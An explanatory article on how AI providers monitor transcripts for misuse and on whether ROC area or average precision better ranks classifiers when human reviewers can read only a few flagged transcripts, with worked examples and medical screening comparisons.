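# Average precision and ROC area for ranking rare harmful AI transcripts when human review is limited

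## How does misuse monitoring work when people can read only a few transcripts?

Misuse monitoring means searching an AI system's records for the few uses that break its provider's rules, such as fraud, planned violence or the sexual exploitation of children. Software does most of the searching because large providers handle far more traffic than any staff could read. People then review the small part that the software has marked as suspicious.

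A transcript is the record of one conversation or of one agent session, in which the AI system works through a task over many steps. A transcript is harmful if it contains the misuse that the provider is looking for, and benign otherwise. A classifier is a program that gives each transcript a score, with higher scores where misuse seems more likely. A provider usually has to choose among several classifiers, or decide whether a new version is better than the previous one. The best choice depends on how the provider uses the scores.

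### From a score to a decision

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published descriptions of their monitoring, which differ in detail but follow roughly the same order. Classifiers score the traffic, software combines the results for an account or a pattern of behaviour, and people review the worst-looking cases and decide what to do.

Monitoring systems score transcripts in several ways. The 2025 documentation for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, describes classifiers that check both prompts and responses and assign a severity level to each category of harm. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), several classifiers can run at once alongside a conversation with the company's model, Claude. Each is itself a Claude model, prompted or fine-tuned to detect one type of violation. OpenAI's *Our commitment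 to community safety* (2026) also lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. A hash match is close to a yes-or-no result, so it leaves little to rank. Classifier scores rise in small steps from almost certainly harmless to almost certainly harmful, so someone has to decide how far down the ranked list to read.

The second step exists because a single message is weak evidence. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing a page or from someone running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and the account's other requests are the only way to tell which. OpenAI looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", according to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Microsoft's system scores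 a customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to talk a model out of its restrictions) therefore raise the score.

Combining transcripts from the same account also improves the chance of detecting misuse. If a classifier flags a harmful transcript only one time in ten, it has about an 88% chance of flagging at least one of twenty such transcripts from an account, provided the misses are independent. They often won't be, since a disguise that worked once will probably work again.

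The click-farm example comes from *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which gives the most detailed public account of this middle stage. Anthropic built the method when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A language model first summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single model input, and a second pass turns them into a report on one user's overall behaviour. The report includes citations to representative interactions and a harm tier, which determines whether people should look at it. A reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts, in case the report relied on unrepresentative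 examples.

Anthropic's staff checked the first-level summaries against the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. The second-level reports were harder to check because they contain more inference. The system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which its written list of harms had not covered. Apart from activity by known red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it), the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, so there may be little misuse to find.

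People review flagged content less often than the phrase "human review" suggests. At Microsoft, flagged content "may be sampled" for a second check, which another AI model does by default. Employees step in only in some cases, when the automated review is not confident enough or is unavailable. They confirm or correct the system's classification, and Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before any suspension. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply for an arrangement under which no employee reads their traffic, though Microsoft warns in its documentation that detection may be less accurate for them.

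OpenAI gives human reviewers a larger role. According to its April 2026 account, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations by looking at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time. They can dismiss a case, lower its priority, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Read literally, this means that a person assesses everything the software flags. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated a week later, says only that the team "may review" flagged content. This weaker claim is probably safer to rely on.

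OpenAI writes in *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* that expert human review happens only when a classifier flags potential abuse. Users and outsiders can also report misuse, but someone misusing a chatbot in private has no reason to report it. A harmful transcript with a low score will therefore usually never be read. This makes the flagging threshold a serious policy choice. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government and promised, among other things, to periodically reassess the thresholds of the systems that detect potential violence.

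### What is public about review capacity

None of these descriptions includes the number of transcripts people can read in a day, which is the figure that matters most for choosing a classifier. They also omit the number of reviewers and the share of traffic that people see. Sumers and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they call human review of unflagged traffic a privacy concern and impractical at the scale of modern deployments.

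European law requires providers to disclose a little more. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* notes that providers must report on the human resources they put into moderation, and it leaves the figures to standard data templates published alongside. A headcount would not show how many transcripts people read, because the letter covers ChatGPT, a video generator, a developer forum and other services, and a moderator who handles complaints about forum posts is not reading agent sessions. More disclosure may follow, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that this puts ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the law, with compliance due by January 2027.

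Press reports supply only some of the missing detail. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. In September 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) described a much larger group that OpenAI pays to read real chats. But those contractors reportedly read them to improve the model, so they should not count as misuse reviewers.

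The companies publish enforcement totals, but these are limited evidence of how many transcripts people can read. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. OpenAI wrote in its EU report for 2024 that a human moderator reviewed uploaded images and videos that its classifiers had flagged as possible child abuse material before any such report was sent. If that still holds, people at OpenAI may be making hundreds of these decisions a day. But the decisions mostly concern single files, and a person can judge an image far faster than a long transcript.

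Ban counts are a worse guide to how much people read, because an automatic rule can close thousands of accounts without human review, and a reviewer can read all day without banning anyone. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. For the second half, the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites company figures of 1.45 million bans and 52,000 appeals. That is nearly 8,000 bans a day, but the total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or connected from unsupported regions.

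So we have to assume a value for the review budget, K, which is the number of transcripts that people can read in a given period.

### An invented log

A hypothetical provider records 1,000,000 transcripts a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its staff can read 500. These numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The provider sorts the day's transcripts by score and sends the top 500, called the review queue, to its staff. The example assumes that each transcript is treated separately rather than linked to an account, that all harms count equally, and that reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they open.

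Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that are harmful, here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. A low prevalence is compatible with a large absolute number. OpenAI's own data, as Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports, put the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%, and with 900 million users that is more than 1.35 million people. (That figure concerns people in distress, not misuse, and it counts users, not transcripts. The arithmetic is the same.)

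At a prevalence of 0.01%, a random sample of 500 transcripts would contain 0.05 harmful ones on average. Staff who read 500 random transcripts a day would find about one harmful transcript every twenty days and miss about 2,000 others. They can find more only by using the scores to choose which transcripts to read.

Now suppose that a classifier places 60 of the 100 harmful transcripts in the queue. The day comes out like this:

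| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the review queue | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Never read | 40 | 999,460 | 999,500 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Three measures follow from the table. They apply to any set of flagged transcripts, and in this case the flagged set is the queue.

- Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful: 60 out of 500, or 12%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
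- Recall is the share of all harmful transcripts that the system flags: 60 out of 100, or 60%. The medical name is sensitivity, or the true positive fraction.
- The false positive rate is the share of all benign transcripts that the system flags: 440 out of 999,900, or about 0.044%.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both get worse as more benign transcripts enter the queue, but they have different denominators. For precision, the denominator is the 500 transcripts that staff read. For the false positive rate, it is all the benign transcripts, which make up nearly the whole log. If 440 of the 500 transcripts are benign, precision is 12%, but the false positive rate can be below 0.05%.

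The review budget also limits the values these measures can take. Only 100 transcripts are harmful, so even a perfect classifier would fill the 500-place queue with those 100 and 400 benign ones, for a precision of 20%. The queue's false positive rate can't exceed about 0.05%, because at most 500 of the 999,900 benign transcripts fit in it.

By comparison, a classifier with a seemingly strong recall of 90% and false positive rate of 1% flags 90 harmful transcripts and 9,999 benign ones on this log. The staff can read 500 of these, about a twentieth. If they choose the 500 at random, they can expect to find four or five of the day's 100 harmful transcripts. To find more, they need the harmful transcripts to rank near the top of the flagged set, and recall and false positive rate don't measure how the flagged transcripts are ranked.

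Accuracy, the share of all transcripts that the system labels correctly, is the most familiar measure of a classifier, but it is useless here. A system that flags nothing mislabels only the 100 harmful transcripts out of 1,000,000, so its accuracy is 99.99%. The classifier in the table catches 60 harmful transcripts a day, but its 440 false alarms and 40 misses lower its accuracy to 99.952%. Even the perfect ranking is less accurate than flagging nothing, at 99.96%, because filling the 500 review places means flagging at least 400 benign transcripts.

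Accuracy does correctly rank classifiers that each flag 500 transcripts for review, because one that catches c harmful transcripts makes 600 − 2c errors. But accuracy only rises from 99.94% for catching none of the harmful transcripts to 99.96% for catching all of them, and a developer who could choose the cut-off and wanted the highest accuracy would often end up flagging almost nothing.

Precision and recall avoid this, and Sumers and colleagues used both to tune their harm tiers, with human judgment as the standard. But both depend on where the cut-off falls. One classifier may look better with 500 reviews and another with 5,000, and a developer with a dozen candidates usually wants one number to sort them by. ROC area and average precision are both commonly used for this. ROC area is the chance that a random harmful transcript scores above a random benign one. Average precision gives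 more credit for harmful transcripts near the top of the list. OpenAI used a measure from the same family in its 2024 report, which described a 42% improvement in "area under precision recall curve" for a new moderation model. The two measures can disagree about which of two classifiers is better, so a developer whose staff can read only 500 transcripts out of a million has to decide which measure to use.

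## What do ROC area and average precision each measure?

Both measures depend only on the order in which a classifier ranks the transcripts, so doubling every score changes neither. A ranked list of ten transcripts is therefore enough to calculate both by hand and see how they come to differ.

Suppose that two classifiers, A and B, rank the same ten transcripts, three of them harmful (H) and seven benign (b):

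| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | H | b | H | b | b | b | b | H | b | b |
| Classifier B | b | b | H | H | H | b | b | b | b | b |

### ROC area counts pairs

On a finished list, ROC area is the share of harmful–benign pairs that the classifier puts in the right order. Here there are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, few enough to count. For classifier A:

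- The harmful transcript at rank 1 is above all 7 benign ones.
- The one at rank 3 is above 6, since only the benign transcript at rank 2 beats it.
- The one at rank 8 is above 2, at ranks 9 and 10.

That makes 15 correctly ordered pairs out of 21, or a ROC area of 0.714. Classifier B ranks two benign transcripts first, then all three harmful ones, then the other five benign ones. Each harmful transcript ranks above five benign ones, which again gives 3 × 5 = 15 correctly ordered pairs and a ROC area of 0.714.

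ROC area is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves down the list. Each harmful transcript moves the curve up by 1/3, and each benign one moves it right by 1/7. The area under A's curve is made up of seven strips, each 1/7 wide. One has height 1/3 (the benign transcript at rank 2), four have height 2/3 (ranks 4 to 7) and two have height 1 (ranks 9 and 10). Their total area is 5/7, or 0.714, the same value as before.

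For a general formula, let the list hold N transcripts, with the m harmful ones at ranks r₁, r₂, and so on down to rₘ. The i-th harmful transcript has rᵢ − i benign ones above it, and each of those is a misordered pair. So:

ROC area = 1 − [(r₁ − 1) + (r₂ − 2) + … + (rₘ − m)] / [m(N − m)]

This formula depends on the ranks only through their sum. A and B tie because 1 + 3 + 8 and 3 + 4 + 5 both equal 12, and any other three ranks that add up to 12 would give the same ROC area. In a longer list, a harmful transcript that falls from rank 3 to rank 8 lowers ROC area by the same amount as one that falls from rank 93 to rank 98.

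### Average precision stops at each harmful transcript

Average precision comes from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. It is the average of the precision values calculated at each harmful transcript in the ranked list, where each value covers all the transcripts from the top of the list through that one.

For classifier A the stops are at ranks 1, 3 and 8, where precision is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/8. The average is (1 + 0.667 + 0.375) / 3 = 0.681. For classifier B the stops are at ranks 3, 4 and 5, where precision is 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the average is (0.333 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.478. In the same notation as before:

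Average precision = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + m/rₘ) / m

There are seven sets of three ranks that each add up to 12. All seven have a ROC area of 0.714, but their average precision ranges from 0.478, for classifier B, to 0.778, for a classifier that puts the harmful transcripts at ranks 1, 2 and 9.

*Is the new model better?* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes average precision as an expected value. It is the precision you would expect if you picked a harmful transcript at random and set the cut-off at its score. This is probably the easiest way to remember it.

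Average precision is also an area under a curve, which plots precision against recall and descends in steps. Some software joins the points with straight lines instead. For classifier A, the straight lines give 0.638 (with the curve starting at a precision of 1) and the steps give 0.681, so two teams can report different values of "AUPRC" for the same ranking. The gap is usually small on long lists.

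A truncated version of average precision ignores everything below some rank k. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, point out that dividing the sum of precisions by k would give even a perfect list a score below 1 whenever the list holds fewer than k relevant items. They instead divide by the smaller of k and m, the number of relevant items.

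### What random and perfect rankings score

A perfect ranking puts the harmful transcripts at ranks 1, 2 and 3. All 21 harmful-harmless pairs are then in order and precision is 1 at each harmful transcript, so both measures equal 1. The worst ranking puts the harmful transcripts at ranks 8, 9 and 10. Its ROC area is 0, but its average precision is 0.216 because precision is still above 0 at each harmful transcript.

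A random shuffle is as likely to put a given harmful transcript above a given benign one as below it, so its ROC area averages one half at any prevalence. The textbook value for its average precision is the prevalence, on the reasoning that a random list has about the same precision at every depth. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses both baselines in testing how well probes (small classifiers that read a language model's internal states) detect faulty tool calls. It also divides average precision by the prevalence to compare language models that make errors at different rates.

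Prevalence only approximates the average precision expected from a random ranking. Bestgen (2015) showed this in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* by listing all ten possible orderings of five documents, two of which are relevant. The mean average precision is 0.593, while the prevalence is 0.40. The mean is higher because average precision uses only the precision at ranks where a relevant document appears, and that document is included in the calculation, so a relevant document placed first by chance has a precision of 1.

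Manzhos and colleagues derived a closed formula for the exact value. For a complete list it comes to:

Expected average precision = (m − 1)/(N − 1) + [(N − m)/(N − 1)] × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/N

With three harmful transcripts in ten, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.222 + 0.228 = 0.450, which is 1.5 times the prevalence of 0.3. Classifier B's 0.478 is only slightly better. Of the 120 ways to place three harmful transcripts among ten, 46 have an average precision at least as high as B's, and 14 have one at least as high as A's. On ROC area, 23 of the 120 match or beat both classifiers.

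Bestgen found that the gap between a random ranking's expected average precision and the prevalence falls below 0.01 once a list has 600 items, so in absolute terms it is safe to ignore for a day's log. In the invented log, the exact random value is 0.000113 and the prevalence is 0.0001. The ratio between them can still matter, and it depends mostly on the number of harmful transcripts. If only 10 of the log's million transcripts were harmful, the expected average precision of a random shuffle would be about 2.3 times the prevalence, and a team that divided its ranking's average precision by the prevalence could mistake that for a weak signal.

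The two measures also respond differently to a change in prevalence. Replace each benign transcript in the example with ten near-copies that score almost the same. Classifier A's harmful transcripts are now at ranks 1, 12 and 53 out of 73, and B's are at 21, 22 and 23. Every pair count has grown tenfold, so both ROC areas are still 0.714. Average precision falls from 0.681 to 0.408 for A and from 0.478 to 0.090 for B. The random average on this longer list is 0.093, so B, which ranks most pairs correctly, scores slightly below the average shuffle. (Most shuffles do worse than that average. A few lucky ones with a harmful transcript at the very top pull it up.)

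### The weight of a single transcript

Yuan, Su and Zhu (2015), in *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests*, express ROC area and average precision in the same form. Each measure assigns a weight to every harmful transcript and is calculated from the average of those weights.

For average precision this takes no work. The weight of a harmful transcript at rank k is the precision at rank k.

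For ROC area, go down all N ranks and add up the recall reached at each. A harmful transcript at rank k raises recall by 1/m at rank k and at every rank after it, which is N − k + 1 ranks altogether. Dividing by N turns this count into a weight of (N − k + 1)/N, which falls in equal steps from 1 at the top of the list to 1/N at the bottom. The adding-up has gone over harmful ranks as well as benign ones, and ROC area concerns only the benign, so a correction that is the same for every classifier takes the surplus out. If W is the average weight:

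ROC area = [N × W − (m + 1)/2] / (N − m)

For the ten transcripts the weights are:

| Harmful transcript | Weight in ROC area | Weight in average precision |
|---|---|---|
| A, rank 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| A, rank 3 | 0.8 | 0.667 |
| A, rank 8 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| B, rank 3 | 0.8 | 0.333 |
| B, rank 4 | 0.7 | 0.500 |
| B, rank 5 | 0.6 | 0.600 |

The ROC weights add up to 2.1 for each classifier, so W is 0.7 and the formula gives (7 − 2)/7 = 0.714. (Yuan and colleagues print a version that subtracts m/2 where the exact count needs (m + 1)/2, a leftover from treating the list as continuous. On this example it would give 0.786. On a log with 999,900 benign transcripts the error is in the seventh decimal place.)

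Both classifiers have a harmful transcript at rank 3. Its ROC weight is 0.8 for both, because that weight depends only on rank. Its weight in average precision is 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B, because A ranks another harmful transcript above it and B doesn't. Yuan and colleagues call the weights in average precision "adaptive" to the test's own performance.

The table shows that it is only loosely true that average precision gives more weight to the top of the list. For classifier B, the weights rise down the list, so the lowest-ranked harmful transcript counts most. Ranking one harmful transcript early raises the weight of every later one. Aslam, Yilmaz and Pavlu (2004), in *Expected Average Precision*, made this visible by rewriting the sum over all pairs of harmful transcripts, including each transcript paired with itself. Each pair contributes 1 divided by the rank of the member further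 down the list. For classifier A, one pair contributes 1, two contribute 1/3 each, and three contribute 1/8 each. Average precision is thus a sum over harmful–harmful pairs in which pairs with a member far down the list count for little, whereas ROC area is a sum over harmful–benign pairs that all count equally.

### What it is worth to correct one mistake

A developer tuning a classifier makes many small changes to its ranking, and the choice of measure determines which changes look like improvements. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present two theorems about this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, which challenges the common belief that average precision is the better measure whenever positives are rare.

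Their first theorem writes both measures in terms of the false positive rate. Set the cut-off at each harmful transcript in turn and take the average over all of them:

ROC area = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

Average precision = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate / share of transcripts flagged)

The second line follows from the definition of precision, which is 1 minus the benign share of the flagged transcripts. Flagged benign transcripts make up (1 − prevalence) × (false positive rate) of the whole log. Dividing that by the share of the log that is flagged, which McDermott and colleagues call the "firing rate", gives the benign share of the flagged transcripts.

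For classifier A, the false positive rates at the three cut-offs are 0, 1/7 and 5/7. They average 0.286, so ROC area is 0.714. The shares flagged, including the transcript at each cut-off, are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Dividing each false positive rate by the share flagged gives 0, 0.476 and 0.893, which average 0.456, so average precision is 1 − 0.7 × 0.456 = 0.681. For classifier B, the false positive rate is 2/7 at all three cut-offs, so ROC area counts the same two false alarms equally each time. Average precision divides that rate by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the two false alarms count most at the first cut-off, where the classifier has flagged the fewest transcripts.

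The second theorem is about the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is swapping a harmful transcript with a benign one directly above it. The swap corrects the order of one of the m(N − m) pairs of harmful and benign transcripts, so ROC area rises by 1/[m(N − m)] wherever the pair is on the list. According to the theorem, average precision rises more the closer the pair is to the top.

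Classifier A twice ranks a harmless transcript directly above a harmful one, at ranks 2–3 and 7–8. Swapping either pair raises its ROC area by 1/21, or 0.048. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision by 0.111, while swapping the lower pair raises it by 0.018, about a sixth as much.

Correcting a mistake nearer the top of the list nearly always raises average precision more, but the theorem that it always does is too strong. Suppose the i-th harmful transcript moves up from rank k + 1 to rank k by swapping places with a harmless one. Its precision goes from i/(k + 1) to i/k, so average precision rises by i/[m × k × (k + 1)], where m is the number of harmful transcripts. The gain shrinks as k grows, but it also increases with i, which is larger further down the list. With harmful transcripts at ranks 5, 6 and 8 of ten, correcting the pair at ranks 4–5 adds 0.0167 and correcting the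 pair at ranks 7–8 adds 0.0179. The published proof includes the false alarm that the swap removes but holds the share of transcripts flagged fixed, although the swap changes that too. Exceptions require precision to rise further down the list. A working classifier has its highest precision near the top, so the theorem's ordering holds for it.

In the invented log, moving the first harmful transcript from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.005 to average precision. Moving the sixtieth harmful transcript from rank 500 to rank 499 adds 0.0000024, about 2,000 times less. Each move adds 0.00000001 to ROC area.

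McDermott and colleagues conclude that the rarity of positives is not what should decide between the measures. What should decide, in their view, is whether the user cares more about mistakes at high scores or at low ones. They recommend ROC area when nobody yet knows how people will use the classifier and when missed cases are the costlier error, and average precision when false alarms are costly and only the top candidates go forward. (A third theorem adds a warning about groups with different prevalence.)

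The first half of that conclusion goes a little far. The explicit prevalence term in their formula is indeed the same for every classifier, but prevalence also enters through the share flagged, and there it changes which mistakes matter. Take a cut-off at which recall is 50%, on a log where 0.01% of transcripts are harmful:

| False positive rate at 50% recall | Precision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% |
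| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.005% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

When harmful transcripts are this rare, cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% is a large gain on the ROC curve but adds less than half a percentage point to precision. Average precision depends almost entirely on how the ranking performs at false positive rates below 1%. If half the transcripts were harmful, the same cut would raise precision from 83% to 98%, and the gap between the two measures would be much smaller.

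Zhou and colleagues reached the same result by a different route. They express the difference between two models, on either measure, as a weighted average of how much better one separates cases from non-cases at each level of risk. The weights are equal for ROC area, but for average precision they increase towards the high-risk end, more steeply as the condition gets rarer. In one of their simulations, non-cases score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. Cases average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 2 under the first model, and 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 under the second. At a prevalence of 5%, the first model is worse by 0.007 on ROC area but better by 0.096 on average precision. Its case scores are more spread out, so many fall among the non-cases, but some are far above nearly everyone else's, and at low prevalence those high scores have the most influence on average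 precision.

### Momentum and stamina

The same trade-off appears in a simpler model in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (Su, Yuan and Zhu, 2013). The model is based on the hit curve, which shows how many cases a reader would have found by each point on the list. Real hit curves bend gradually as finds become rarer, but the model uses two straight lines. Over the first fraction α of the list, a constant share β of the transcripts are harmful. Over the rest of the list, the share is a lower constant.

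They call β the momentum of a test and α its stamina. Momentum is how fast the test finds cases at its best, and stamina is how long it keeps that up. (They also call β the initial "true positive rate", a phrase that usually means recall. Here it means precision at the top of the list.)

If π is the prevalence, ROC area under this model is exactly:

ROC area = 1/2 + α(β − π) / [2π(1 − π)]

ROC area depends on the product of momentum and stamina, so greater stamina can make up for mediocre momentum, and two very different tests can have the same ROC area.

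For the comparison with average precision, Su and colleagues rescale both measures so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. ROC area becomes 2 × (ROC area) − 1, and average precision becomes (average precision − π)/(1 − π). They then show that:

Rescaled average precision ≈ β × rescaled ROC area

So of two tests with equal ROC area, the one with more momentum has the higher average precision.

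The result requires a hit curve made of two straight lines and a list long enough to treat as continuous. The relation doesn't hold for the ten transcripts, where dividing one rescaled measure by the other gives 1.27 for classifier A, since a share can't exceed 1.

The derivation also replaces the logarithm of α with α − 1, which is accurate only when α is close to 1, meaning that the good stretch covers nearly the whole list. In misuse monitoring, it covers a tiny fraction of the list. For the top 500 of a million transcripts, the logarithm is −7.6 and the approximation is −1. This error barely changes average precision when harmful transcripts are rare, because the logarithm multiplies a term for the harmful transcripts in the second stretch, where precision is close to zero. With 60 of the day's 100 harmful transcripts in the top 500 and the other 40 scattered evenly below, the full formula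 gives an average precision of 0.0722 and the approximation gives 0.0720. The error is larger when harmful transcripts are common. At a prevalence of 10%, with β at 0.8 and α at 0.05, the full formula gives 0.43 and the approximation gives 0.38.

Su and colleagues checked the relation on hit curves that bend. They simulated 500 subjects with normally distributed scores, at prevalences of 10% and 50%, for a weak test and a strong one. They divided rescaled average precision by rescaled ROC area, drew the result as a straight line over the hit curve, and judged by eye that it matched the initial slope well. Even the lower prevalence is a thousand times that of the invented log. If a classifier's hit rate falls steadily from the first transcript onwards, there is no single initial rate to match, and the ratio is better read as a rough summary of precision near the top.

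With those limits in mind, the model is useful for seeing what a given ROC area leaves open. Suppose that a classifier for the invented log finds 60 of the 100 harmful transcripts at a steady rate in its good stretch, and scatters the other 40 evenly over the rest of the million:

| Good stretch | Momentum | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 transcripts | 60% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
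| First 500 transcripts | 12% | 0.80 | 0.072 |
| First 5,000 transcripts | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.007 |

ROC area is the same for all these rankings to two decimal places, while average precision differs about fiftyfold between the top and bottom rows. But staff who read the first 500 transcripts each day would catch 60 harmful ones whether those were in the first 100 places or the first 500, and only about 6 if they were scattered over the first 5,000.

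## Why do some medical statisticians prefer average precision for rare diseases?

Screening programmes test many people who feel well in order to find the few who have a disease. Diagnostic tests often use the same equipment on people whom a doctor already suspects of being ill. Mammography is used for both, and researchers have usually judged it by ROC area in both. Yuan and colleagues, whose 2015 paper supplied the weights in the previous section, think average precision suits screening better.

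These statisticians argue that clinicians want to know how likely a patient with a positive result is to be ill. That probability is the test's precision, which falls as the disease gets rarer, while ROC area stays the same. A developer who chooses among hundreds of candidate tests by ROC area could therefore pick one whose positive results are mostly false alarms when few people have the disease.

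Yuan and colleagues support their case with three examples and five objections to ROC area, some better than others. One objection is that ROC area compares an ill person with a healthy one, but two people drawn at random are seldom such a pair (the chance is about 2% at 1% prevalence), so the measure has little to do with screening. But the usual reading of average precision also starts by drawing an ill person at random, which is no more realistic. A better objection is that ROC area picks the same test whether the disease is common or rare, although the best test may differ between the two populations.

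### Prostate markers and copied controls

The first example uses blood samples from 83 men with late-stage prostate cancer and 82 healthy men. An earlier team had found 779 proteins in such samples that might signal the disease. About half the men in this comparison are ill, which is nothing like a screening population, so Yuan and colleagues copied the healthy men ten times and then a hundred times to lower the prevalence to about 9% and 1%. They followed two pairs of markers, chosen because the two measures disagreed about them:

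| Marker | ROC area, original data | ROC area, 1% prevalence | Average precision, original data | Average precision, 9% | Average precision, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8355 | 0.849 | 0.783 | 0.856 | 0.606 | 0.571 |
| 7819 | 0.850 | 0.857 | 0.802 | 0.370 | 0.062 |
| 9149 | 0.832 | 0.793 | 0.822 | 0.512 | 0.225 |
| 5074 | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.833 | 0.306 | 0.043 |

At 1% prevalence, marker 8355 has nine times the average precision of marker 7819, although its ROC area is lower. In the second pair, marker 5074 has the higher ROC area at every prevalence. Its average precision is slightly higher than the other marker's when half the men are ill, but far lower at 1% prevalence.

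Copying every healthy man equally shouldn't have changed the ROC areas. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shift to how tied scores were handled and call it a minor detail. For marker 8355, the shift is 0.066, which is larger than the original gap within either pair. It's safer to say that the first two markers both have an ROC area of 0.85.

The copying is a bigger problem. When each healthy man counts a hundred times, a patient who ranks below just one of them has at least a hundred false alarms above him, so precision at his rank falls sharply, while it stays at 1 for any patient who ranks above all the healthy men. The averages in the table imply that about 45 of the 83 patients scored above every healthy man on marker 8355, and at most five did on marker 7819. The difference between 0.571 and 0.062 therefore depends mostly on where the single highest-scoring healthy man happened to rank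 on each marker.

If the study had included one more healthy man, with an unusually high level of marker 8355, copying him a hundred times like the others would have lowered the marker's average precision from 0.571 to about 0.12. A real population with 83 patients at 1% prevalence would contain about 8,200 different healthy men, and a few of them would probably have unusually high levels. Even if none of 82 healthy men exceeds a cut-off, its true false positive rate could be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At 1% prevalence, precision at that cut-off would then be about 13%, not 100%. Marker 8355 may well be the better screening test, but 82 controls are too few to tell.

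### Three tests with the same ROC area

The second example avoids this problem by assuming the whole distribution of scores is known. Wald and Bestwick (2014), in *Is the area under an ROC curve a valid measure*, described tests whose scores are normally distributed in both healthy and ill people, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in healthy people. Yuan and colleagues took three of these tests, which differ in how widely the scores of ill people spread. The mean for ill people is set so that each test has an ROC area of 0.75.

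| Standard deviation among the ill | Recall at a 5% false positive rate | False positive rate at 50% recall | Average precision, 50% prevalence | Average precision, 9% | Average precision, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 17% | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 39% | 11% | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 47% | 7% | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

At a 5% false positive rate, the test in the bottom row finds twice as many ill people as the one in the top row. ROC area does not reflect this difference, but average precision ranks the three tests correctly at every prevalence.

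But average precision at 1% prevalence differs sevenfold between the same two tests. Most of the difference comes from extremely high scores. About 11 in 100 ill people score above 4 with the widest spread, while hardly any do with the narrowest. Fewer than one healthy person in 10,000 scores that high. The result therefore depends on healthy scores becoming rare as quickly as a normal curve predicts, far beyond the range that a study of 82 controls could check.

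The wide-spread test is better than the narrow one up to a recall of about 71%, and worse beyond that. To catch 90% of the ill, it has to flag about 85% of healthy people, compared with 63% for the narrow test. A programme that had to find nearly everyone would therefore be right to choose the narrow test, even though it has the lowest average precision in the table. However, false positive rates this high would probably make all the tests unsuitable for such a programme.

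### Digital and film mammograms

The third example is a real screening trial, in which more than 42,000 women had both a digital and a film mammogram. Radiologists read the two separately and scored each from 1 to 7 for suspicion of cancer. Over the next 15 months, doctors confirmed 335 cancers, a prevalence of just under 0.8%.

Digital mammography had the higher ROC area, 0.753 against 0.735. Film had the higher average precision, 0.166 against 0.144. Each of those averages has a standard error of about 0.02, roughly the size of the gap between them, and Yuan and colleagues think there is probably no clinically significant difference. The trial can't show which measure picks the better technology if neither technology is clearly better. Its table of scores is still useful, because it shows where the disagreement comes from. Adding up the cancers from the highest score downwards gives:

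| Scores included | Digital | Film |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 53 cancers in 109 readings | 62 cancers in 116 readings |
| 4 to 7 | 138 in 1,170 | 136 in 1,058 |
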